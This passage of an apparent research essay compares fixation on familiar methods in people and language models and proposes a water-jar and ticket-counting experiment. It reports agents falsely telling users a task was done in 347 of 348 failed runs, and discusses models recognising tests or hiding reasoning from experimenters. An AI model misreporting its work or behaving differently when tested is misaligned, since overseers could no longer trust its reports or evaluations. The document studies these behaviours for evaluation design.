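Someone who already knows a method doesn't have to look for another, and each use gets quicker with practice, as it did for Crooks and McNeil's students. But a standard transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation per token on the fortieth problem as on the first. It does slightly more as the history grows, because the attention heads compare each new token with more earlier ones. The familiar method, B − A − 2C, also takes more tokens to write than A − C.

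Repetition also does not reliably make a model more accurate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy on individual turns fell as the task continued. Sinha and colleagues note that people usually improve at such a routine.

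Reusing a familiar method can earn a model more reward if its training penalized length. Suppose the familiar method and a shortcut are equally accurate, and training subtracts a fixed amount of reward per token. Looking for a shortcut takes 200 tokens of reasoning, and using one shortens the answer by 30 tokens. Even if every problem has a shortcut, searching lowers the total reward, however small the penalty per token. But if the penalty counts only tokens in the final answer, searching doesn't reduce the reward, and using the shortcut increases it.

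A length penalty could therefore encourage or discourage fixation, depending on which tokens it counts. A model trained to avoid long searches might also keep avoiding them when the penalty no longer applies. The penalty during training would explain how the tendency arose, but the model would no longer benefit from it.

### Two meanings of attention

Eye-movement studies of chess players suggest that a familiar method can direct people's attention towards information that fits it. A player examining the squares of a familiar checkmate can't examine another part of the board as closely at the same time.

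Attention in a transformer is a calculation. For the current token, a head gives each available token j a matching score s_j and converts the scores into weights:

weight_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

An attention head takes a weighted average of the information at different tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If a head puts 90% of its weight on earlier answers, only 10% remains for everything else, including the new jar sizes. This resembles the competition for human attention. However, another head in the same layer can put 90% of its weight on the jar sizes at the same time, and later components can use the results from both.

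A large attention weight doesn't prove that a token influenced the answer. Wan and colleagues put the first three tokens of the context in a separate "sink" category. Transformers often give such tokens a lot of weight even when they carry little useful information. Wan and colleagues also averaged all the heads in the final layer, which could have hidden individual heads whose attention was still concentrated on the current task.

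They have one piece of more specific evidence, which is that their training method reduced attention to the matching positions in earlier replies by about 10% more than to those replies overall. A general shift away from the history would not produce that difference. The result is still a correlation, and to establish a cause, researchers would have to change the relevant attention heads and check whether the model then switched methods.

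The medical experiments used written reasoning as the counterpart to eye movements, and it may be a better one than attention weights. But a model can use a clue without mentioning it, so written reasoning is also an incomplete record.

### Warnings, failures and fresh starts

The fourth premise is only partly true of people. Luchins's warning helped many of them, but many also returned to the long method after the extinction problem. Warning prompts have likewise helped some models and not others, and some agents went back to tools that had repeatedly failed.

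A failed attempt is evidence against a method, but it also adds another example of the method to the context, which can make a model more likely to use it again. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of such examples by replacing some of a model's earlier totals with wrong ones. The more errors they put in the history, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect on that turn when the history was correct. The models got no feedback on the earlier totals, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone points out the errors.

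Asking the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns reduced it. Qwen3 models with extended reasoning were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models favor succeeding at the task over continuing the text. Another possible reason is that the models worked out each turn separately, since their reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers.

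This result seems to conflict with the altered puzzles, where extended reasoning often made Qwen3 less accurate. But the puzzles tested a habit in the model's weights, while the bad examples here were in its context. Fresh reasoning may protect a model from bad examples while giving it more opportunity to return to a familiar solution.

New instructions don't always break the pattern either. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that in long conversations, models' final answers were usually very similar in meaning to their previous answers, even when the previous answers were misleading or wrong. This similarity alone can't identify a bad habit, because a properly revised answer may still share most of its content with the old one. The paper's analysis of failed conversations is stronger evidence, because most of the failures originated in earlier replies.

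The next table compares how a warning, a failure and a fresh start can affect each kind of solver.

| Solver | Warning | Failure | Fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | May prompt a search | May prompt a search, but the old method can return | Impossible |
| Model with fixed weights | Changes the context | Provides evidence against the method and another example of it | Removes the practice but leaves training defaults |
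| Agent with external memory | Lasts if the agent saves it | Helps later if the agent saves and retrieves it | Works only if someone also clears the memory |
| Model in training | May make the better method appear in samples | Can change the weights if other answers earn more | Does not undo changes to the weights |

During training, a warning could make the model try the direct method often enough for a reward to reinforce it, but the model might then learn to use that method only when the warning is present.

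### The case that reuse is sensible

In *Computational Brain & Behavior*, Binz and Schulz challenge the assumption that the shortest solution is always the best one. This assumption underlies a view common to all four premises, that fixation is a failing. Their argument is an example of *resource-rational analysis*, which counts the effort of thinking as part of what a decision-maker is trying to optimise (*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, 2026).

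Binz and Schulz fitted a computational model to Luchins's results. The model balances the expected usefulness of a choice against the time needed to make it. It starts with preferences among the methods and changes them only as far as the benefit justifies the time. It assumes that people prefer solutions that take little physical effort, avoid demanding mental calculations, and learn what kinds of problem to expect. When Binz and Schulz removed any one of these three assumptions, the model could no longer reproduce all of Luchins's results.

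A common way to write a trade-off of this kind is to choose the probabilities π that maximise

expected usefulness − λ × KL(π, π₀).

π₀ is the solver's initial preferences, KL measures how far π departs from them, and λ sets the penalty for departing. With two methods, the optimal odds of using the direct method are the initial odds multiplied by exp(d/λ), where d is the direct method's advantage in usefulness.

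Suppose d is 1, and practice lowers the initial probability of the direct method from 50% to 10%. The table gives the probability of using the long method.

| Cost of changing preferences | Without practice | With practice | Fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (λ = 0.25) | 2% | 14% | 12 points |
| High (λ = 1) | 27% | 77% | 50 points |

If hurrying people raises λ, that would explain why time pressure made Luchins's participants keep the long method more often. The same mathematics describes reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from an earlier policy. But in that case π₀ comes from an earlier version of the model, and developers set λ, which has nothing to do with time pressure.

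The fit to Luchins's results doesn't establish that people make this trade-off. Other combinations of habit and effort might produce the same choices, and the data come from one researcher's experiments.

### When searching stops paying

A simpler calculation shows how practice could make it sensible to stop looking for a shortcut. Suppose that a solver initially considers every possible frequency of shortcuts equally likely. After n problems without one, the probability that the next problem has a shortcut is 1/(n + 2). If a search takes 2 seconds and always finds any shortcut, and a shortcut saves 10 seconds, searching pays when

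10/(n + 2) > 2.

| Problems without a shortcut (n) | Chance of a shortcut next | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5.0 seconds |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3.3 seconds |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2.5 seconds |
| 3 | 1/5 | 2.0 seconds |
| 5 | 1/7 | 1.4 seconds |

At n = 3, searching is expected to save only as much time as it takes, so it no longer helps. After Luchins's five practice problems, searching would waste time on average.

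The calculation can even justify a return to the long method after the extinction problem. Suppose the solver missed the shortcuts in the two critical problems and counts them, along with the five practice problems, as having none. After the extinction problem, the solver has counted one shortcut in eight problems. The estimated chance that the next problem has one is (1 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 1/5, and the expected saving is again exactly 2 seconds.

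This simple rule ignores the value of a discovery for later problems. If fifty problems remain, finding a shortcut once could save time on all of them, so it makes sense to search longer. The rule also implies that a solver who has stopped searching will never start again while the old method works. Yet most students in the five-jar experiment eventually found the direct method even though the old one had not failed.

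*Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* similarly argues that while the current strategy still works, finding and learning a new one can take more effort than it saves, particularly in the short term. But the paper's title suggests that search effort alone is not a sufficient explanation, because someone who has already seen the alternative no longer has to look for it.

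An even more serious objection is that the old method still interfered with the chess players and the think-aloud participants in *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, who had already decided to search. A wish to avoid the effort of searching can't explain that interference.

### Whether this account applies to models

The part of the account about learning what to expect applies well to models. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on several tasks, including one where they had to predict the next ball from an urn. For an unfamiliar urn with m types of ball, the ideal estimate for a type that has appeared k times in n draws is

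(k + 1)/(n + m).

With two types and k = 0, this is 1/(n + 2), as in the shortcut calculation. Depending on their training, the networks' predictions came close to this ideal, to the ideal for a network that had memorised the urns it trained on, or to a mixture of the two. A formula with three fitted values predicted the mixture very accurately. The urn networks had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head, so a model can learn from a run of examples without an induction head.

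A preference for simple patterns could also contribute to fixation. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Occam's Razor* that transformers could identify the simpler of two kinds of process even when both fitted the examples. In the water-jar task, five practice answers fit both "use B − A − 2C" and "find the shortest solution", and a model might adopt the first because it is simpler. The experiments used sequences and linear equations, so applying their finding to water jars is speculative.

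The part about the effort of searching is much less likely to apply to models. If searching takes no effort, the expected saving from a possible shortcut justifies the search at every value of n. A model asked for the fewest pours should then always look for a shortcut, unless its training discouraged searching. The rational account therefore explains why practice changes what a model expects, but usually not why the model would act on that expectation without checking.

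A defender could reply that the model is optimising text prediction, which its initial training rewarded, and that after five long solutions another long one is a good prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly argue that whether learning from context counts as rational depends on what one assumes about the model's training and constraints.

The strongest objection to this reply is that researchers who choose the goal after seeing the behaviour can describe nearly any product of training as rational. Sinha's models followed wrong totals with more errors, even though this saved no effort and the correct numbers were still in their context. Another mistake may be a good prediction of how a text full of mistakes continues, but it is useless to someone who wants the right total.

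To avoid this problem, the account needs to specify the goal and the costs in advance. For example, if the solver finds a shortcut in one of the five practice problems, the estimated chance of another is 2/7. With the same costs as before, the expected saving is 2.9 seconds, so the solver should keep searching.

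## A water-jar test for models

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have tested a language model on Luchins's full sequence of practice, critical, extinction and recovery problems. The "Water Jug" task in some benchmarks is a different puzzle. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the solver must reach a target amount by filling, emptying and pouring between two jugs. This version tests whether a model can keep track of a long series of steps, and it has no practice phase.

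Other experiments contain parts of the sequence. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (2024) adapted a test in which infants who have repeatedly seen an object hidden in place A still look there after seeing it hidden in place B. Models saw several multiple-choice questions whose answer was always A, then one whose answer was B, which they sometimes got wrong even though they could otherwise answer it. In MemTrapBench, Wang and colleagues did establish a method for solving problems, but each item ended after one test question. Xu and colleagues gave agents the equivalent of an extinction problem without any critical problems before it.

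The rest of this section proposes a protocol for the full experiment. Nobody has run it yet.

### Generating the problems

A critical problem needs jar sizes for which both methods give the same amount. If the direct method is A − C, this means

B − A − 2C = A − C, so B = 2A + C.

If the direct method is A + C, the same steps give B = 2A + 3C. A program can therefore pick A and C at random and calculate B. With A = 41 and C = 12, for example, B is 118 and the goal is 53.

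For an extinction problem, the program adds an amount d to B and keeps the goal at A − C or A + C. The direct method still works, but the practised method now misses the goal by d. For a practice problem, the program sets the goal to B − A − 2C and picks B so that neither A − C nor A + C equals the goal.

| Type | A | B | C | Goal | B − A − 2C gives | Direct method gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
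| Practice | 37 | 146 | 11 | 87 | 87 | 26 or 48 (fails) |
| Critical | 41 | 94 | 12 | 29 | 29 | 29, by A − C |
| Extinction | 43 | 106 | 13 | 30 | 37 (fails) | 30, by A − C |
| Recovery | 29 | 82 | 8 | 37 | 37 | 37, by A + C |

The program then has to look for unintended solutions. Any solution has the form

aA + bB + cC = goal,

where a, b and c are whole numbers, negative if the solver pours that jar off. The number of jarfuls is |a| + |b| + |c|, which is four for the practised method and two for the direct method. Only 575 combinations use seven jarfuls or fewer, so the program can try them all and reject any practice problem that has a second solution. The practice and extinction problems in the table pass this check. One of the practice problems that Greenberg and colleagues used, with jars of 20, 67 and 13 and a goal of 21, would fail it, because 3A − 3C is also 21.

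Critical problems with A − C as the direct method always have a third solution, 3A − B, which equals A − C because B = 2A + C. In the example, the solver pours jar A into jar B three times, and B fills up on the third pour, leaving 29 units in A. This solution takes four jarfuls, the same as the practised method, so the scorer should count it separately. Critical problems with A + C as the direct method are cleaner because their extra solution, 3A + 4C − B, takes eight jarfuls.

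Jar sizes and goals should cover the same ranges in every type of problem. Otherwise a model could learn that a very large jar B means a practice problem. The program should also generate new numbers for each run, since published problems, including the ones above, may end up in training data.

Greenberg's participants entered how many of each jar to add or subtract. That makes scoring easy, but every practice answer would contain the same numbers, −1, 1 and −2, which a model could copy without solving the problem. It is better to ask for the amounts, such as 146 − 37 − 11 − 11, and have the scoring program match them to the jars.

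### A software version

A model may recognise the jar problems from its training, so the protocol needs a version that looks different. Suppose an agent has to report how many open tickets a project has in a customer-support system. An old function, list_tickets, returns one page of tickets at a time, so counting them takes four calls. A new function, count_tickets, returns the total in one call. The agent has both functions from the start, with documentation stating which kinds of project each one covers.

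| Type | Old call | New call |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Works | Does not cover this kind of project |
| Critical | Works | Works |
| Extinction | Returns an error | Works |
| Recovery | Works | Works |

The service does not change during a run. The agent could choose the right call every time from information it already has, just as a person could find A − C from the jar sizes. Xu and colleagues changed their services without notice.

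A program should check the reported number against the stored tickets, because an agent's own report is a poor measure of success. In 347 of 348 failed runs in Xu and colleagues' tests with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience told the user that the task was done.

Fewer documentation searches would not by themselves show fixation either. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that agents with earlier experience in their context looked up less information and finished in fewer steps, but also succeeded more often. The important measure in the ticket task is which call the agent uses when both work.

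### Where the practice goes

The experiment has three arms, which put the practice in the context, in an external memory or in the weights.

In the context arm, the model should solve the practice problems itself, earlier in the same conversation. Hand-written answers can introduce other habits, such as the checking step that agents copied in the study by Xu and colleagues.

In the memory arm, an agent solves the practice problems and writes a note about what it learned, which the experimenter then supplies in a new conversation. The effect may be smaller than in the context arm. In Xu and colleagues' tests, outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when it stayed in the conversation and by 20 to 30 points when the agent stored it as notes or reusable code. The experimenter should keep each note and record whether it states the method, since an agent can't carry over a method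 it never wrote down. Runs without the note should give the same results as runs with no practice. If they don't, something else has leaked into the new conversation.

The fine-tuning arm requires an open-weight model. The experimenter trains copies of it on solved practice problems, then tests each copy in a new conversation that contains no practice problems. Other copies get the same amount of training on mixed problems. Forty examples seen once may hardly change the weights, so a lack of fixation after so little training would be weak evidence about habits in weights generally. The experimenter should also train some copies on the same examples many times, and report the number of updates as well as the number of problems.

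Each arm uses 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems, the same amounts Crooks and McNeil used. The smaller amounts matter because much of the effect can appear early. In Xu and colleagues' tests, success with outdated experience was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten.

### The mixed-practice control

A model that has solved forty problems has a much longer context than one that has solved none. A control group therefore solves the same number of problems, but with different methods, to separate the effect of length from the effect of repeating one method. Each problem has a solution of four jarfuls, such as B − 2A − C, A + B − 2C or 2B − A − C, and no method appears more than twice. The control leaves out B − A − 2C, which would teach the habit, and A − C and A + C, which would teach the shortcut.

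Mixed practice shows a model that the method keeps changing, which might make the model more flexible than it would be with no practice. The experimenter therefore still needs a control group with no practice. If the two control groups' results differ, the experimenter should report fixation relative to each group.

### Two sets of instructions

In half the runs, the model has to find any correct solution, and in the other half it has to find the one with the fewest jarfuls, or the fewest calls in the software version. A long solution to a critical problem is a mistake only when the model was told to find the shortest one.

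The request should appear in the message for every problem, including the practice problems, where the long method is the shortest. Xu and colleagues found that where an instruction is placed can determine whether agents follow it. When they put an instruction to check the documentation in the system prompt, which sets general rules at the start, agents followed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final tasks. When they attached the same instruction to the final request, every agent followed it.

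### One run, step by step

For the context arm, a run goes as follows:

1. Explain the rules with a two-jar example.
2. Give the practice problems, or the same number of mixed problems. After each answer, state only whether the amount is right.
3. Give two critical problems, one with A − C as its direct method and one with A + C, in random order.
4. Save the conversation and make two copies of it.
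5. In one copy, give an extinction problem, with a second attempt if the first is wrong. In the other, give a two-jar problem of about the same length that neither method can solve.
6. Give both copies the same two recovery problems.

In the memory and fine-tuning arms, the practice takes place beforehand, and the test conversation begins with the rules and continues from step 3.

Steps 4 to 6 follow the branching design Ye used, so the experimenter can compare recovery problems that come after an extinction problem with those that don't.

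Counting the models that give B − A − 2C again on the second attempt in step 5 measures perseveration separately.

### Scoring the results

The scoring program classes each answer to a critical or recovery problem as practised, direct, another correct method, or wrong. Let L be the share of runs that use the practised method on the first critical problem. After n practice problems,

fixation = L(n practice problems) − L(n mixed problems).

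Suppose L is 60% after forty practice problems, 15% after forty mixed problems and 5% with no problems beforehand. The practice history then raises L by 55 percentage points, of which 10 come from solving forty problems of any kind and 45 from repeating one method.

The main score should use only the first critical problem. When the model reaches the second, its answer to the first is already in its context, so a long solution to the second may come from imitating that answer.

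On the extinction problem,

extinction failure = F(n practice problems) − F(n mixed problems),

where F is the share of runs that get the first attempt wrong. The experimenter should also report how many failures used B − A − 2C and how many called the problem impossible, as many of Luchins's participants did.

Recovery needs a double comparison. Let D₁ be the share of runs that use the direct method on the first recovery problem after an extinction problem, and D₀ the share that do so in the other copy. Then

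recovery = (D₁ − D₀ after practice) − (D₁ − D₀ after mixed problems).

The first bracket measures how much the extinction problem helps a practised model. The second removes any help the problem would give a model without the habit.

In Crooks and McNeil's study, 7% of the students who had done forty practice problems used the direct method on both early critical problems, and 29% used it on both recovery problems. Students who had done no practice, and so had no habit to recover from, also improved, from 76% to 95%. Subtracting their 19-point gain from the practiced students' 22-point gain leaves only 3 points that might reflect recovery from fixation.

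The unpractised students started so high that they could have gained at most 24 points, which makes it questionable to compare the groups by subtracting one gain from the other. Comparing odds avoids that ceiling and leads to a similar conclusion. The odds of using the direct method rose about 5.4-fold among students who had done forty practice problems and 6-fold among those who had done none.

The same subtraction gives gains of 48, 27 and 41 points after one, five and ten practice problems, and 7 points after twenty. These figures suggest that one extinction problem can undo a little practice but not a lot, though the groups were too small to establish this. Crooks and McNeil also gave everyone the extinction problem, so their data do not show whether it caused any of the improvement. Some students may have got better at jar problems without it. In the proposed experiment, the copy without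 an extinction problem would measure how much improvement occurs anyway.

### How many runs

For a comparison between two groups, the usual formula for the number of independent trials in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two groups. The value 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 55% and 45%, the formula gives

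n = 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01 ≈ 390.

Detecting a 10-point difference near 50% therefore takes about 390 independent trials per group, while a 5-point difference takes about four times as many and a 20-point difference takes fewer than 100.

The recovery score combines four rates instead of two, so it has more random variation. If the two copies of a conversation behave independently after the split, detecting a 10-point recovery effect takes about 780 saved conversations per group. The number falls if the copies tend to behave alike, because their shared variation cancels out.

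Asking a model the same problem many times does not produce independent trials. If m replies share a problem and the correlation between them is ρ, then N replies are worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 40 sequences of problems, ten replies to each and a correlation of 0.3, the 400 replies are worth only about 108. It is better to generate 390 different sequences and run each one once.

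The analysis also has to treat related results as a unit when estimating uncertainty. Ye did this with all the branches from one saved session, and Xu and colleagues did it with all the runs of one task. In the fine-tuning arm, the unit is the trained copy. A thousand replies from one copy cannot show whether another training run would have produced the same habit, so the experimenter needs several copies for each condition, trained with different random seeds.

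The full context arm has eleven groups: one with no practice, plus a practice group and a mixed group for each of the five other amounts. With two sets of instructions and 390 runs in each group, it needs 8,580 runs per model. A smaller first experiment could use only 0, 5 and 40 problems and the request for the fewest jarfuls, which would take 1,950 runs. The experimenter should choose the main comparison and the rules for excluding runs before seeing any results, as Xu and colleagues did for most of their conditions with complete documentation.

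### Checking that the model can solve the problems

Before the experiment, the model should solve a separate set of extinction problems in new conversations. If it fails many of them, later failures may come from inability rather than habit. It should also solve practice problems on request, because a model that can't carry out B − A − 2C can't form a habit of using it.

Performing well in practice does not show that a model has either ability on the test. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) compared agents in a familiar computer environment and a changed one. Scores in the familiar environment could overstate how well an agent adapted to the changed one, and some models' rankings also changed.

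Runs that fail the practice problems are harder to handle. Greenberg and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than six practice problems by the intended method, and Xu and colleagues repeated an agent's earlier task up to ten times until it succeeded. Both rules ensure the solver has practised the method, but they can also select a practice group that is better at arithmetic than its control. The main analysis should therefore include every run. A second analysis can exclude runs with low practice accuracy, applying the same cutoff to the mixed group.

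The best models may find the direct method on every critical problem in every group. Their fixation score would then be zero, but possibly only because the problems are too easy. The five-jar task that Ninomiya and colleagues used is harder and looks less like Luchins's. Its practised method is C − D − E and its direct method is C − A, so both work when A = D + E. A program can generate critical problems that satisfy this equation and extinction problems that don't. The experimenter should also turn off tools that run code, because a model may use them to search every combination.

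### Hidden reasoning

A model may find the direct method in reasoning that the experimenter can't see, then answer with the practised one. Comparing its answers under the two sets of instructions can help detect this. If it gives long answers only when the instructions don't ask for short ones, it could probably find the shortcut but had no reason to use it.

The amount of reasoning can also change the result. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, more reasoning effort reduced the loss from a changed environment for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, but the effect on Kimi-2.6 went up and down. A result at one setting may therefore not hold at another, so the experimenter should test at least two. The experimenter should also record whether the software keeps the reasoning from earlier problems in the context. If it deletes that reasoning, the practice consists only of the final answers.

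### Models that know the experiment

Binz and Schulz cite a 1993 paper by Lane and Jensen whose title states that knowing about Einstellung "facilitates problem solving". Crooks and McNeil could exclude students who already knew the jar problems, but an experimenter can't do the same with models, because nearly all of them were probably trained on text about Luchins.

New numbers prevent a model from recalling a particular answer, but it may still recognise the experiment from the three jars and a goal. If a model shows less fixation with Luchins's original numbers than with new ones, it may remember the shortcuts. If it shows less fixation on new jar problems than on the software version, it may have recognised the experiment, although the two tasks could also differ in difficulty.

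Ye searched agents' written reasoning for signs that they knew they were being tested. Explicit mentions of a test, benchmark or experiment appeared in none of 35,095 passages from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 37 of 44,240 from MiMo-V2.5. A similar search would be useful here, but a model can recognise a test without writing about it. After each run, the experimenter can also ask the model, in a separate copy of the run, whether the problems resemble a known experiment. A "yes" shows that the model can make the connection when prompted, which is weaker evidence that it recognised the test during the run than an unprompted mention would be.

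### Telling the explanations apart

At least four explanations could account for a model's use of the long method, and they predict different results across the arms.

*Context copying* means continuing a pattern in the text the model has been given. The experimenter can test for this directly by rewriting the answers from a finished practice phase so that each uses the same method but has different wording and a different jar order. If fixation falls sharply, the model was mostly copying the wording.

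*Feedback That Backfires* found a large effect of this kind in six small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. After a failed action, the models became more likely to write the same action again. The paper compared this with a context containing the same action and a reply that did not indicate whether it had worked. The presence of the action's text accounted for 83% of the increase, and replacing the text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the increase. The size of the effect in the water-jar test is hard to guess, because much larger models may depend less on exact wording and a failed action is different from a successful practice answer.

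A *habit in the weights* is a preference added by fine-tuning on practice problems. It should appear in new conversations where the model has no examples to copy.

A *training default*, like those Jang and colleagues studied, makes models use the long method more often in both the practice and control groups, so it does not raise the fixation score.

*Sensible reuse* is the explanation that a model keeps a familiar method because searching for a better one takes effort. To test it, the experimenter can replace one of the practice problems with a critical problem and point out the shortcut afterwards. If the explanation is right, the model should then search more often.

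Several of these explanations may be true of the same model, so no single arm is enough to choose between them. For example, a model that copies its context and also defaults to long solutions would show fixation in the context arm and a high rate of long solutions without practice. The table gives the results to expect if only one explanation applies.

| Explanation | Practice in context | Practice in external memory | Practice by fine-tuning | Request for the fewest jarfuls | Recovery problems after an extinction problem |
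|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context copying | Fixation grows with practice and falls when the wording varies | Fixation if the note contains the method | No fixation in a new conversation | Little change | Small shift to the direct method, because one new example competes with many old ones |
| Habit in the weights | No fixation | No fixation | Fixation grows with the number of updates and appears in new conversations | Little change | Any shift disappears in a new conversation |
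| Training default | Long method equally common with and without practice | Same as in context | Equally common after practice and mixed training | May lower use of the long method equally in all groups | Same shift in practice and control groups |
| Sensible reuse | Fixation if shortcuts seem rare and searching is costly | Fixation if the note suggests that shortcuts are rare | Fixation if training teaches the model that shortcuts are rare | Fixation mostly disappears, unless training made long searches costly | Larger shift if the model expects many more problems |
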